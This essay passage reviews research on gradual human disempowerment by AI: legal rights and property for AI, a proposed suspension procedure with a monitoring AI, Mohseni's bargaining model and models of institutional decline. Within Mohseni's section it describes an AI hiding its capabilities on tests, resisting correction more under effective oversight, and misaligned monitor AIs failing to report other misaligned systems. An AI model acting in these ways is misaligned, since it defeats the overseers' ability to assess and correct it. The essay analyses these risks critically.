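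Peaceful trade can also reduce people's influence. Suppose an AI system offers $100,000 for a plot of land that its owner values at $90,000, then makes the same offer to every other landowner in the county. Every seller gains and nobody breaks the law, but people end up owning none of the land.

Supporters of AI property rights have two replies. The first is that a sufficiently powerful AI system might accumulate wealth even without legal status, as AI Frontiers points out, and legal ownership would make that wealth easier to see and tax. The second is that AI systems that own property would have a reason to defend property law, which also protects human owners. The second reply is weaker, because AI systems with enough power might be able to change the law to protect only themselves.

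### Whether a peaceful loss would be acceptable

Matthew Barnett, who favours legal freedom for advanced AI systems, thinks some loss of human influence could be acceptable. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which people's share of wealth and power shrinks but AI systems do not impoverish them or take away all their rights.

Barnett's moral argument starts with children, whom we let grow up, gain legal freedom and perhaps become powerful. He argues that if an AI system had an equally sophisticated mind, we could not justify treating it differently just because it was not biological.

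Barnett illustrates the peaceful kind with the landowning aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats invested in industry and prospered, even as their class lost its dominance. Duvenaud uses the same history to show that people with land and connections can miss out on new wealth. Even if Barnett is right, most people today own much less than the aristocrats did, so they would have less to invest in an AI economy.

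Another weakness of the comparison with children is that parents cannot choose what their children will want, whereas developers have considerable influence over an AI system's goals. A company could train a system to hand its earnings back to the company and vote as the company preferred. Giving that system legal freedom would mainly increase the company's influence.

Barnett would extend freedoms to AI systems cautiously, and he argues that systems with no lawful way to pursue their goals would have more reason to rebel. But his definition of peaceful disempowerment assumes that people remain safe. Once people had lost most of their influence, they might be unable to ensure their safety, and relative disempowerment could become absolute.

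People might also give up their influence to systems that feel nothing. Barnett might not consider that a mistake, because he thinks a being's preferences can matter morally even if it cannot feel pleasure or pain.

### Giving freedom away

People could lose influence by being kind to AI systems. Customers might prefer digital minds that want to run their own lives over ones that are content to serve. For example, a widow who buys a digital copy of her late husband may want it to have all his opinions and his dislike of taking orders.

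Suppose voters first forbid companies to delete digital minds. A few years later they decide that unpaid work is slavery, so they give digital minds the right to be paid and to own property. Finally they give digital minds the vote because those minds pay taxes. Each decision might be well-intentioned, but humans could end up as a small minority of voters with a shrinking share of the wealth.

People could lose out even if digital minds shared human values, because a government that cared equally about humans and digital minds might still spend less on humans, as in Duvenaud's example of an acre of land.

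The vote would be the hardest of these rights to take back. Humans could repeal digital minds' right to own property while humans were still a majority of voters. Once digital voters outnumbered them, humans would need digital voters' consent to repeal digital minds' right to vote.

People could instead offer digital minds their own jurisdiction, where the minds would govern themselves but have no vote in human elections. People would keep their formal influence, but their safety would depend on a more powerful neighbour respecting the border.

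Legal rights for AI systems look unlikely at present. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77 per cent of registered US voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11 per cent said advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Opinion could change if digital minds became people's friends or relatives. Caviola and Saad's participants expected a sizeable minority of citizens to support civil rights for digital minds.

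### Rights with an off-switch

In a paper published in October 2026, Alexander and Simon ask whether people could give future AI systems fundamental rights and still switch them off. They consider what the law should do if someone builds an AI system that can reason, take moral responsibility and keep promises, and a state recognises it as a natural person. Unlike a company, a natural person has fundamental rights that the state cannot revoke. Alexander and Simon do not think today's language models qualify for such rights, and they do not recommend building systems that would.

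They suggest that one of those rights would be continued existence. Deleting the system would violate this right, but pausing it and storing its weights and current state would not. The system would lose its liberty for a time, as a person does in quarantine, but would experience nothing while suspended. Courts often allow governments to restrict liberty for public safety, and proportionality tests favour the least restrictive measure that works, so suspension should be lawful in almost every case where a system is dangerous.

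Alexander and Simon outline a procedure for preventing harm:

1. A trusted monitoring AI, which is not itself a legal person, detects signs of danger and temporarily suspends the system.
2. A board of humans and AI persons examines the evidence, while an agent represents the suspended system.
3. The board restores the system or keeps it suspended.
4. The government reviews the suspension at regular intervals and may have to justify continuing it.

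An AI person that had already caused serious harm would face a trial. Some jurisdictions could delete it, under the same standards as the death penalty. Alexander and Simon think these guarantees could make shutdown easier, since a system that expects people to restart it has less reason to resist.

The proposal is a good answer to the claim that AI rights would make an off-switch illegal, but it is less clear that people would keep effective control of the switch. Suppose 100 of 1 million AI persons are dangerous, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly suspends 1 per cent of the others. It would suspend 99 dangerous systems and about 10,000 harmless ones.

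If each review took one person ten hours, the reviews would take about 100,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 50 people. With a billion AI persons and the same error rates, the government would need more than 50,000 reviewers. It might then leave most of the work to AI, and the human members of the board could approve decisions they had not examined.

The off-switch also does little about gradual disempowerment. AI systems that buy land legally, pay their taxes and vote give a board no reason to suspend them, even if there are a million of them. Alexander and Simon do not discuss wealth accumulation or voting rights. A government could limit both, but the limits might be hard to defend once it had recognised AI systems as natural persons with equal dignity. Alexander and Simon suggest, however, that humans might deserve extra protection as a vulnerable class, which could help justify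 such limits.

Legal permission to suspend an AI system would also be of little use if people had no fallback for the services it ran.

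## A bargaining model of lost leverage

Whether people can credibly threaten to switch off an AI system depends on what each side would lose if they did. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) mathematically models this kind of bargaining between people and AI. Mutualism is biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Some economists and AI researchers hope for a lasting mutualism in which people stay well off because AI still needs them.

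Mohseni argues that being needed will not protect people indefinitely. American farmers kept horses because they needed them, and most of the country's horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

### How a peaceful agreement can leave people worse off

Suppose a farming town earns 100 a year before an AI company arrives. The company can outbid the town for water, so the town's income will fall to 50 if it refuses to deal. The company offers 60, and the town accepts because that is better than refusing. Nobody has used force or broken a promise, but the town is 40 worse off.

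In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party gets if negotiation fails. Each party can expect to do at least that well, but its disagreement point may be worse than its position before the parties met.

Mohseni's model divides one unit of resources between the human population and the AI population. It treats the AI as having goals only in the sense that it reliably acts as if it did. These symbols describe the bargain:

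| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | People's share of the resources |
| *s* | Productivity of resources in human hands, which was 1 before AI |
| *x̄* | Smallest share that sustains human work and institutions |
| *θ* | AI independence: the fraction of its productivity the AI keeps without people |
| *γ* | Fraction of the AI's full output that people can destroy if bargaining fails |
| *δ* | Fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if bargaining fails |
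| *p* | The AI's bargaining power, from advantages such as patience and speed |
| *α* | Alignment: how much weight the AI gives to people's welfare, from 0 to 1 |

People's welfare is 1 − *e*<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *x* is their share of resources and *s* is how productive resources are. Before AI, they had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.63. A share of 1/*s* gives them the same welfare, so if AI makes resources five times as productive, they need only 20 per cent of them to live as well as before.

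The basic model measures welfare, not influence. In this example, it would count people whose share fell from 100 to 20 per cent as no worse off, despite their severe relative disempowerment.

### When exchange can benefit both sides

An AI that doesn't care about people (*α* = 0) will give them resources only to get something in return. Let *κ* be its output when it has all the resources and works at full productivity. Without people's cooperation, it can take everything but produces only *κθ*. If it gives people a share *x* large enough to sustain their work, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*).

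The AI gains from the deal only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*, so it will give people less than 1 − *θ*. People gain only if they get more than 1/*s*. Their share must also be at least *x̄*, because a smaller payment would cost the AI resources without securing their cooperation. A deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other therefore exists only if

*θ* < 1 − max(1/*s*, *x̄*)

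The AI's capability, *κ*, does not appear in this condition because it multiplies the AI's output equally with and without a deal. A much more capable AI could have good reason to trade with people if it still depended on them.

Suppose *s* is 5 and people need a share of 0.1 to keep working. The larger of 1/*s* and *x̄* is 0.2, so both sides can benefit only if *θ* is below 0.8. If *θ* is 0.5, any share between 20 and 50 per cent benefits both sides. If *θ* is 0.85, the AI would still give people up to 15 per cent, enough to keep them working but not to match their earlier welfare. People could therefore still have jobs, and the AI could still need them, when trade could no longer make them better off than they were before AI.

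People can also gain leverage by threatening to destroy part of the AI's output. If the AI is fully independent, refusing a deal leaves it with *κ*(1 − *γ*), so it will accept any human share below *γ*. In this example, people must be able to destroy more than 20 per cent of the AI's output to get the share they need.

The two sources of leverage can add up. If *θ* is 0.9, the AI would lose 10 per cent of its output without people, which is too little to protect them. If people could destroy another 15 per cent, the AI would be willing to give them as much as 25 per cent, which is enough.

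A threat to destroy a fixed amount of output weakens as the AI's output grows. People who can destroy 30 units have a strong threat against an AI that produces 100, but they can destroy only 3 per cent of the output of an AI that produces 1,000. That would be enough only if *s* had risen above about 33. Mohseni does not count a peace that rests on threats alone as mutualism, because the AI would be better off without people.

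### Why people could lose out while AI still needs them

The condition shows whether a mutually beneficial deal exists, but the parties may agree on a different one. Mohseni uses a standard rule that chooses the deal with the highest value of

(people's gain)<sup>1−*p*</sup> × (AI's gain)<sup>*p*</sup>

where each side measures its gain from its own disagreement point. As *p* rises, the AI's gain counts for more. An employer who can wait a year for a settlement has this kind of advantage over a worker who has to pay rent next week.

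The values below follow from Mohseni's equations, assuming *s* is 5, people need a share of 0.1 to keep working, the AI would lose half its output without them, and people would lose half their earlier welfare if bargaining failed.

| AI's bargaining power (*p*) | People's share | People's welfare (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 0.52 |
| Close to 1 | 10% | 0.39 |

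The AI needs people just as much in every row, but in the last two rows people are worse off than they were before AI. They still accept the deal because they would get only 0.32 if bargaining failed.

Mohseni also traces an illustrative path, measured from 0 to 1, on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise, along with the cost of conflict to people. An AI that does not care about people stops making them better off at 0.27, mainly because of its rising bargaining power. At that point it would still lose about two thirds of its output without people. Its independence would not rule out a mutually beneficial deal until 0.63.

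This is the model's clearest result about the order in which protections fail. If real economies behaved the same way, people could lose the benefits of being needed while most of them still had jobs and paid taxes.

Part of the result is built into the model, however. People cannot benefit once no mutually beneficial deals remain, so the benefit has to end by 0.63. How much earlier it ends depends on the path Mohseni chose, where bargaining power rises fastest at the start. Under the same equations, the benefit would end at about 0.37 if bargaining power rose at a constant rate, and at about 0.56 if it stayed at its starting value of 0.15.

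The result also requires people to lose something when bargaining fails. If the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them, *δ* would be zero. People could then refuse a bad deal and keep their earlier welfare, however strong the AI's bargaining position was.

Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of values to see how common the gap was. A mutually beneficial deal existed in 62.3 per cent of them, but the parties reached one without any alignment in only 36.8 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

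### How much alignment people would need

Once people have no leverage, they can stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. If the AI is fully independent and has nearly all the bargaining power, it must have an alignment above

*κ*/(*κ* + *s*/*e*)

where *e* is about 2.72. With *s* at 5, this is about 0.84 when *κ* is 10, 0.98 when *κ* is 100 and 0.998 when *κ* is 1,000. A more capable AI gives up more of its own output for each unit of resources it leaves to people, so it has to care about them more. The exact numbers depend on the units in which the model measures each side's payoff. For any fixed choice of units, the requirement approaches perfect alignment as *κ* rises and *s* stays the same.

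Growth could prevent this. If *s* rises in proportion to *κ*, from 5 to 50 as *κ* rises from 10 to 100, the requirement stays at about 0.84. Mohseni doubts that technology can keep reducing people's need for land, food and energy indefinitely.

People may also want to keep the ability to correct the AI. In an extension of the model, even an AI with modest goals needs some alignment to accept correction. It needs more as oversight becomes more effective, because an AI that expects people to correct it has more to lose by letting them. An AI could therefore resist good human review more than careless review.

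### Promises made during the transition

People might try to protect themselves by halting AI development before they lose their leverage. Suppose they receive 60 a year under the present arrangement. Further development could give them 80 and leave the AI better off too, but the AI would then be strong enough to offer them only 40. If it cannot make a binding promise to pay 80, people are better off stopping now, even though both sides would have preferred to continue with people receiving 80.

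Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of Germany before the First World War. According to one hypothesis, fear of Russia's growing power contributed to the war, and Russia could not credibly promise to limit its expansion. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects the problem to be especially serious with AI, whose capabilities may rise quickly and in jumps.

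Mohseni calculated how often people would halt development when both sides could have done better by continuing. In one example, people did this in 65 per cent of the possible future conditions if the AI had no alignment, and in 86 per cent if its alignment was 0.8. Moderate alignment made halting more common because it gave people a better initial deal to protect. These mutually harmful halts disappeared only when alignment rose above about 0.995.

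A binding promise would also solve the problem, but people would have to secure one early. Later they would be negotiating with a stronger AI, which might also find a way around the promise's enforcement. People could therefore permanently lose the chance to get a binding promise while they still had considerable leverage.

People also need to know how capable the AI has become. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to perform badly on tests. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to it and evaluators catch 40 per cent of attempts at concealment. Hiding its abilities then has an expected benefit of 60, so the AI gains by doing so if the disadvantages total less than 60. The same incentive applies to well-aligned systems, so concealment would not prove bad intentions. Mohseni's result assumes that highly capable systems are fairly rare, since otherwise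 people would not trust a low score.

### When less aligned systems spread

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so the AI population can change even if no individual system does. Mohseni supposes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A variant that leaves 20 per cent to people then grows more slowly than one that leaves nothing, unless somebody penalises the second. The penalty could be a fine, retirement by its developer or lost customers.

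The misaligned variant spreads if its expected penalty is smaller than the share the aligned variant gives away. If monitors catch 50 per cent of misaligned systems and remove 30 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is 15 per cent, so the misaligned systems spread. If monitors catch 80 per cent, the expected penalty is 24 per cent and the misaligned systems die out.

Using AI systems as monitors makes this protection more fragile. In the model, misaligned monitors do not report other misaligned systems, so detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. With 80 per cent detection at the start, misaligned systems would die out if they made up less than about 17 per cent of the population and take over if they made up more. People might cross this point of no return without noticing, because the monitors would report fewer problems as the real number rose.

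Selection also makes the loss happen earlier on the illustrative path. Mohseni began with a mixed population in which 80 per cent of the systems had an alignment of at least 0.99. Average human welfare fell below its pre-AI level at 0.75 when the mix stayed fixed, at 0.49 with moderately fast selection and at 0.29 with fast selection.

A single well-aligned AI would not solve the problem. It would give resources to people while less aligned systems kept theirs and grew, so its share of total resources would shrink.

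These results assume that variants spread by keeping resources. That is plausible for systems that run businesses and pay for their own computing, but at present developers and customers choose which systems to copy, which is more like animal breeding than natural selection. Mohseni treats these choices as sanctions, but they would protect people only if developers and customers could recognise misalignment and were willing to act on it.

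### Which people keep their leverage

AI could depend heavily on human work without depending on any particular worker. Suppose an AI needs to hire one of ten identical towns to maintain a power plant. Each town earned 100 before AI and would now earn 50 without the contract. The towns undercut one another until one of them does the work for 50, even if the plant is worth 1,000 to the AI. If all ten towns bargained together, they could demand more.

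The same reasoning applies to controls on computer chips. They may give people leverage over AI, but the leverage belongs to whoever runs the controls. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs. This elite stays better off than before AI, even without alignment, until the AI is 92 per cent independent. When the AI is 50 per cent independent, the rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off.

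The gap in this example comes from Mohseni's assumptions that most people have less bargaining power than the elite and lose more in a conflict. If most people matched the elite on both, they would need no alignment at 50 per cent independence. The assumptions are reasonable for workers whom employers can easily replace, but less so for workers in a country with strong unions. If the assumptions hold, most people would lose their leverage well before the few who control essential supplies do, and the loss could be missed in average human welfare.

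Davidson's objection that gradual disempowerment may leave a few people in charge fits this result. For the case where AI remains a tool, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the other party to the bargain, so *α* describes how much they care about everyone else.

### How far the assumptions hold

**Rising independence.** The model assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, disagree about how soon AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that it could maintain and expand its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years, because robots are hard to make cheap, reliable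 and easy to repair.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she points out that self-sufficiency also depends on deployment. An AI system that could run a power plant would still depend on people if they kept running the plant themselves. She expects companies to automate their own supply chains quickly once they can.

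Lee expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with people doing the rest. If that remainder is essential, *θ* could stay low for decades, because it measures what the AI could produce without people, not the share of tasks it performs. A mutually beneficial deal would then remain possible, but individual workers might not have much leverage. Lee imagines AI directing workers through cameras and earpieces, who might be easy to replace.

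**Insatiable goals.** The claim that people would eventually need near-perfect alignment assumes that the AI can always use more resources. *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this is likely because an AI with many goals can always use more resources if even one of those goals can never be fully satisfied. For example, an AI might keep spending resources to become slightly more certain that it had finished a simple task.

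Developers might be able to train AI systems to value additional resources less the more they have. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes a system that would prefer a 51 per cent chance of receiving about $394 to a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems things they want that are easy to provide, such as high scores, as long as developers do not catch them behaving dangerously. Both proposals depend on rebellion being risky, and both acknowledge that this protection could fail once AI was powerful enough to be almost certain of winning.

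The main condition for exchange does not require insatiable goals. When Mohseni repeated the calculations with goals whose value did not grow with capability, people still benefited without alignment in 36.8 per cent of cases, and none of the remaining cases required near-perfect alignment.

In most of the model, all AI systems are one party and all people are another. Competition between AI systems would get people better terms, but at most a share of 1 − *θ*. It is uncertain whether the systems would compete. Goldstein suggests that they could coordinate through online polls and shared funds. *Risk-Averse AIs* leaves open whether copies of the same system would care about payments to one another.

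In the model, humanity can halt AI development with a single decision. In practice, rival companies and governments would each have to stop, which may be harder to coordinate, so people could lose the ability to halt development earlier than the model implies.

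## How one failure spreads, and what can reverse it

Workers who lose their leverage over employers can still turn to the government, which can tax and regulate those employers. Newspapers can expose ministers, and courts can restrain both ministers and employers. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems will often fail to correct one another, and that the links between them could spread the damage from the loss of one safeguard.

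### Three ways the damage could spread

The links between systems work equally well for good and bad purposes. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. If AI makes the economy less responsive to people, the firms that benefit will have more money to spend on making politics and culture less responsive too. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems might be better than people at finding ways to use one system to influence another.

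Tobacco is also an example of repair. Researchers, courts and governments turned against the industry, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from over 40 per cent in the mid-1960s to little more than 10 per cent. But this took about half a century, and the industry's opponents had working courts, elections and newspapers throughout.

Trying to repair one protection can create a new weakness, a problem Kulveit and colleagues describe as shifting the burden. If people ask the state to protect culture from AI, the state gains power over what they read and watch. If they then give voters more direct control over the state, anything that manipulates voters has more effect on the law.

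Safeguards can also fail together without damaging one another, because the same incentives affect every system. AI companies resist some regulation to protect future profits, states compete for military and economic advantage, and some people want society to accept their relationships with AI. A remedy that stops one failure from causing another may leave these incentives in place. For example, limits on corporate political spending could stop companies from using their profits to weaken elections, but would not stop a ministry from automating its offices to save money.

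None of this gives special support to Sahoo's claim that culture comes first.

### When state payments replace wages

Kulveit and colleagues use redistribution as their main example of a shifted burden. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year and pays $15,000 in tax. AI then takes over her job, and the government pays her $35,000 a year from taxes on AI profits.

| | With a job | With a state payment |
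|---|---|---|
| Wage | $50,000 | $0 |
| Tax she pays | $15,000 | $0 |
| State payment | $0 | $35,000 |
| Money she can spend | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Cost of her public services | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Effect on the budget if she emigrates | Loses $5,000 | Saves $45,000 |

She can spend as much as before, but the government would now save money if she left, when it used to lose money. She can no longer put pressure on it by withholding work or taxes, and it could ruin her by withholding the payment.

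She still has a vote. If most voters lived on the payment, a party that threatened to cut it would probably lose. Politicians are often afraid to cut pensions for the same reason. The danger is that her income would now depend on elections continuing to work, whereas before she could have earned a living even under a government that ignored her vote.

Alaska is a small real example. The state has no personal income tax and has paid residents an annual dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to roughly $1,000. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Alaskans then elected a governor who had promised full payments. Their votes influenced the dispute, but the legislature still paid less than the old formula required. However, most Alaskans had other income, and the cut applied to everyone, so it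 was not a way to punish critics.

A government that must pay everyone the same amount cannot cut off its opponents without also cutting off its supporters. The threat of losing payments is much greater if officials can decide who qualifies. A government could give people shares in AI companies instead, but then people would depend on courts to protect their property.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest using taxes on AI to subsidise human participation in important sectors. This could preserve skills that people would otherwise lose. It would do less to preserve workers' leverage, because an employer who keeps someone mainly for the subsidy has little to fear from a strike.

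### Disempowerment spirals

*Disempowerment spirals*, an essay in the newsletter Strange Cities, tries to explain why people might fail to stop a threat even after it becomes serious. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens people's ability to respond to it. For example, a criminal organisation taking over a city might intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, which makes its next crime easier.

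The essay divides the capacity to respond into three parts:

- **Reasoning** means noticing the problem and working out what to do. Misleading AI news could weaken it.
- **Coordination** means acting together. It could suffer if people confided in AI companies' chatbots instead of their colleagues.
- **Implementation** means carrying out the response. A court that had lost its trained staff might know what to do and be unable to do it.

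Losing one safeguard does not always lead to losing others. Someone who loses her job can no longer strike, but she has more time to organise a protest. Mass unemployment could therefore strengthen protests even as it weakens strikes.

The essay also argues that the point of no return usually comes well before people are at their weakest. Suppose people can put 100 units of effort into fighting a problem, and this falls by 10 units a year. Containing the problem takes 20 units at first, but that amount grows by half each year. After three years, they have 70 units and need about 68. After four, they need about 101 and can no longer contain it, though they still have 60 per cent of their original capacity.

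This is a good reason to act early, but it does not show that AI will cause such a spiral. The essay suggests that most existential risks probably follow something like this pattern, though it acknowledges having no tight argument for this.

### Harms that accumulate before a crisis

A spiral can also leave people vulnerable to unrelated problems, as HIV can make an otherwise minor infection fatal. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a similar process in which AI causes a series of smaller harms that gradually weaken society, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

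Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. People censor themselves because of surveillance, and fabricated material has made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into wars. Governments cannot coordinate a response, partly because people no longer trust them or one another.

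In this scenario, the earlier harms turn a terrible blackout into a permanent catastrophe. People might have been able to tolerate each one for years, so its importance would have been easy to underestimate before the attack.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with institutions breaking down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that institutions may keep running efficiently after they stop serving people. A country could prepare for a breakdown by keeping spare power stations, but those would not help it regain control of a government that still worked.

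Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic only partly supports this argument, because international connections also helped scientists develop and distribute vaccines. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the idea behind it.

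### A model in which capacity can only fall

Sahoo offers a simple mathematical model in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. It describes how an institution loses the ability to contest and change AI decisions:

*C*<sub>next year</sub> = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*)

*C* is the institution's human capacity, and *D* is the share of decisions it delegates to AI, from 0 to 1. *U* is 1 if the remaining capacity goes unused and 0 if people use it. Sahoo also assumes that institutions delegate more as their capacity falls, which creates a spiral.

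These results follow from the equation if *D* and *U* stay the same for 15 years:

| Delegation to AI | Human capacity | Yearly multiplier | Left after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | In use | 1.00 | 100% |
| Half | In use | 0.96 | 54% |
| Full | In use | 0.92 | 29% |
| Full | Unused | 0.83 | 6% |

Capacity never rises in any row because the equation has no term for rebuilding it, so the model assumes much of what it is supposed to show. In the model, an institution that hires experts, reopens a training college or takes decisions back from AI can at best stop the decline.

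Sahoo tests slower and faster rates of loss and finds that capacity always falls below a point of no return, after 8 to 50 years. This is weak evidence that the conclusion is robust, because capacity that keeps shrinking by at least a fixed percentage, with nothing to restore it, will eventually fall below any threshold above zero. The paper also reports that a full set of reforms leads to recovery, but the printed equation cannot produce that result.

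The rates are doubtful. To support a loss of 8 per cent a year from delegation, Sahoo combines studies that measured losses per year, per month, per change of role and per "task cycle". One study reportedly found that people's ability to correct AI fell by 10 to 15 per cent a month. If that continued for a year, they would lose 72 to 86 per cent of that ability, but the paper cites this finding for an annual rate of 10 to 15 per cent.

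The rate for unused capacity has the same problem. Sahoo cites monthly losses of 5 to 20 per cent and converts them to an annual rate of 8 to 12 per cent, but compounding them gives 46 to 93 per cent. Institutions may not decline that fast, because some of the figures concern individual memory, which may have little to do with how a ministry keeps its expertise. One of the works cited for memory loss is titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory".

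The same loss may also be counted in both rates. When an institution delegates all its decisions, its staff usually stop practising, so a study of delegation would already include much of the effect of disuse.

Sahoo checks the model against US federal spending and reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. The paper describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 per cent of total federal spending, which cannot be right because the total was more than $2 trillion in 2007. Even if the dollar figures are correct, spending is only a rough measure of expertise, and almost all of this period came before governments could delegate much to advanced AI.

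The model is still useful for stating the argument precisely. The proposed reforms, such as protected budgets for long-term work and mandatory human deliberation on important decisions, could be sensible independently of the model. But its estimate of 15 to 20 years until a point of no return deserves little weight.

### How weakness moves between democratic institutions

A model based on real institutions could show whether decline in one is followed by decline in another. Zaytsev, Kuskova and Coppedge (2026) attempt this in *Trajectory-Aware Reliability Modeling of Democratic Systems*, using V-Dem ratings on 15 indicators in 139 countries over about 35 years. Sato and colleagues also used V-Dem ratings to study the order of democratic decline.

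The model first estimates how well past changes in each indicator predict later changes in the others. It puts the results in a matrix, where each entry describes the influence of one institution on another. It then uses the matrix to forecast all the indicators together, and estimates the chance that each will fall below a danger level within five years. That level is the 20th percentile of ratings in the model's training data.

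A simplified example shows why the strength of these influences matters. Suppose each point lost in judicial independence lowers press freedom by 0.3 points the next year, and each point lost in press freedom lowers judicial independence by 0.2 points the year after. A 10-point fall in judicial independence would then lower press freedom by 3 points, which would lower judicial independence by another 0.6 points. The damage would spread but soon fade. If each lost point instead lowered the other measure by 1.2 points, the successive falls would be 10, 12 and 14.4 points, and the damage would keep growing until something stopped it.

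Kulveit and colleagues explain why harmful influences between systems exist, but not whether they are strong enough to sustain a spiral. An estimated matrix of such influences could help settle this, but Zaytsev and colleagues do not print theirs, so readers cannot see which institutions tended to weaken which others. They also treat the matrix as a guide for forecasting, not a final claim about causes.

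They compared the model's forecasts with those of two standard methods that estimate risk from a country's current ratings. Their model did better than one of these, the Cox model, for most indicators. Results against the other, a discrete-time hazard model, were mixed:

| Better forecasts from the network model | Better forecasts from current ratings |
|---|---|
| Whether officials are elected | Clean elections |
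| Direct votes, such as referendums | Participation in civil society |
| Local and regional government | |

Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that some institutions fail mainly because they are already weak, while others fail because weakness spreads to them. This is a reasonable interpretation, but better forecasts from the network model do not prove it. That model could forecast better because it captures complicated patterns over time, even if the institutions do not affect one another. The paper's text also reports which model did better but not the accuracy scores, so it is hard to judge how good any of the forecasts were.

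The results suggest that watching one institution at a time could miss some approaching failures. Like the findings of Sato and colleagues, they provide little evidence about automated states.

### Conflict, divergence and reversal

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out opposition. Part of the argument is that people react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that ruins it. A prediction about AI could likewise change what happens, including by provoking resistance that stops the prediction from coming true.

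He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development. This could happen before such AI exists. He imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and opponents who have lost work or independence because of it.

He cites early signs of this resistance, including hunger strikes, writers' strikes, and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. He also thinks the professionals whose jobs AI threatens may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

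The historical evidence for Jedlička's argument is mixed. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking textile machines punishable by death. Farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. These revolts show that people resist, but Jedlička accepts that their direct effects were often short-lived.

Countries may also follow different paths. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's employment protections could soften the effects of job losses, while the Chinese government has more control over both AI companies and public debate. A failure in one country would then not necessarily lead to the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

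His criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and asks when corrective feedback would become too weak to contain the damage. The 2040 scenario also includes protests and riots. A more accurate objection is that resistance in these accounts tends to fail or make things worse. Kasirzadeh, for example, expects governments to increase surveillance when citizens resist it.

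Jedlička accepts that resistance could fail, and says a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also says gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. His argument is a reason to think a smooth decline in human influence is less likely, but we can't use it to estimate how much less likely a permanent loss is.

### What rebuilding would change

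Sahoo's equation is a good place to test the importance of reversal, because we can add the missing term. Suppose an institution replaces 5 per cent of its missing capacity each year by bringing in experts from elsewhere:

*C*<sub>next year</sub> = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*) + 0.05 × (1 − *C*)

Even with full delegation and complete disuse, capacity now settles at about 23 per cent instead of falling towards zero, because the amount gained each year eventually equals the amount lost.

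Rebuilding may be harder if an institution's remaining experts have to train all the new ones without outside help. The added term then becomes 0.05 × *C* × (1 − *C*), so an institution with few experts left recovers very slowly.

The next table compares these assumptions. The institution delegates everything for 15 years, leaving its human capacity unused, then stops delegating and uses its remaining capacity for another 15 years. The 5 per cent rate is invented.

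| How the institution rebuilds | Capacity after 15 years | Capacity after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot | 6% | 6% |
| Experts come from elsewhere | 25% | 65% |
| Remaining experts train others | 10% | 19% |

After 30 years, the institution that can bring in experts has more than three times the capacity of the one that has to train its own. Even the institution that can bring in experts has not fully recovered, although it spent as long rebuilding as declining.

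Jedlička's point about divergence matters in practice because a country that keeps human judges could later help train judges for one that did not. If every country automated its courts at the same time, nobody could provide that help. Competition might push countries that way, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, so preserving expertise somewhere could be valuable even if most countries gave it up.

The revised model also leaves out politics. It assumes that an institution can decide to stop delegating, but a government whose AI suppliers fund its budget might not dare to. A high rate of rebuilding would not help if nobody had the power to start it.

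### Signs of resistance in 2026

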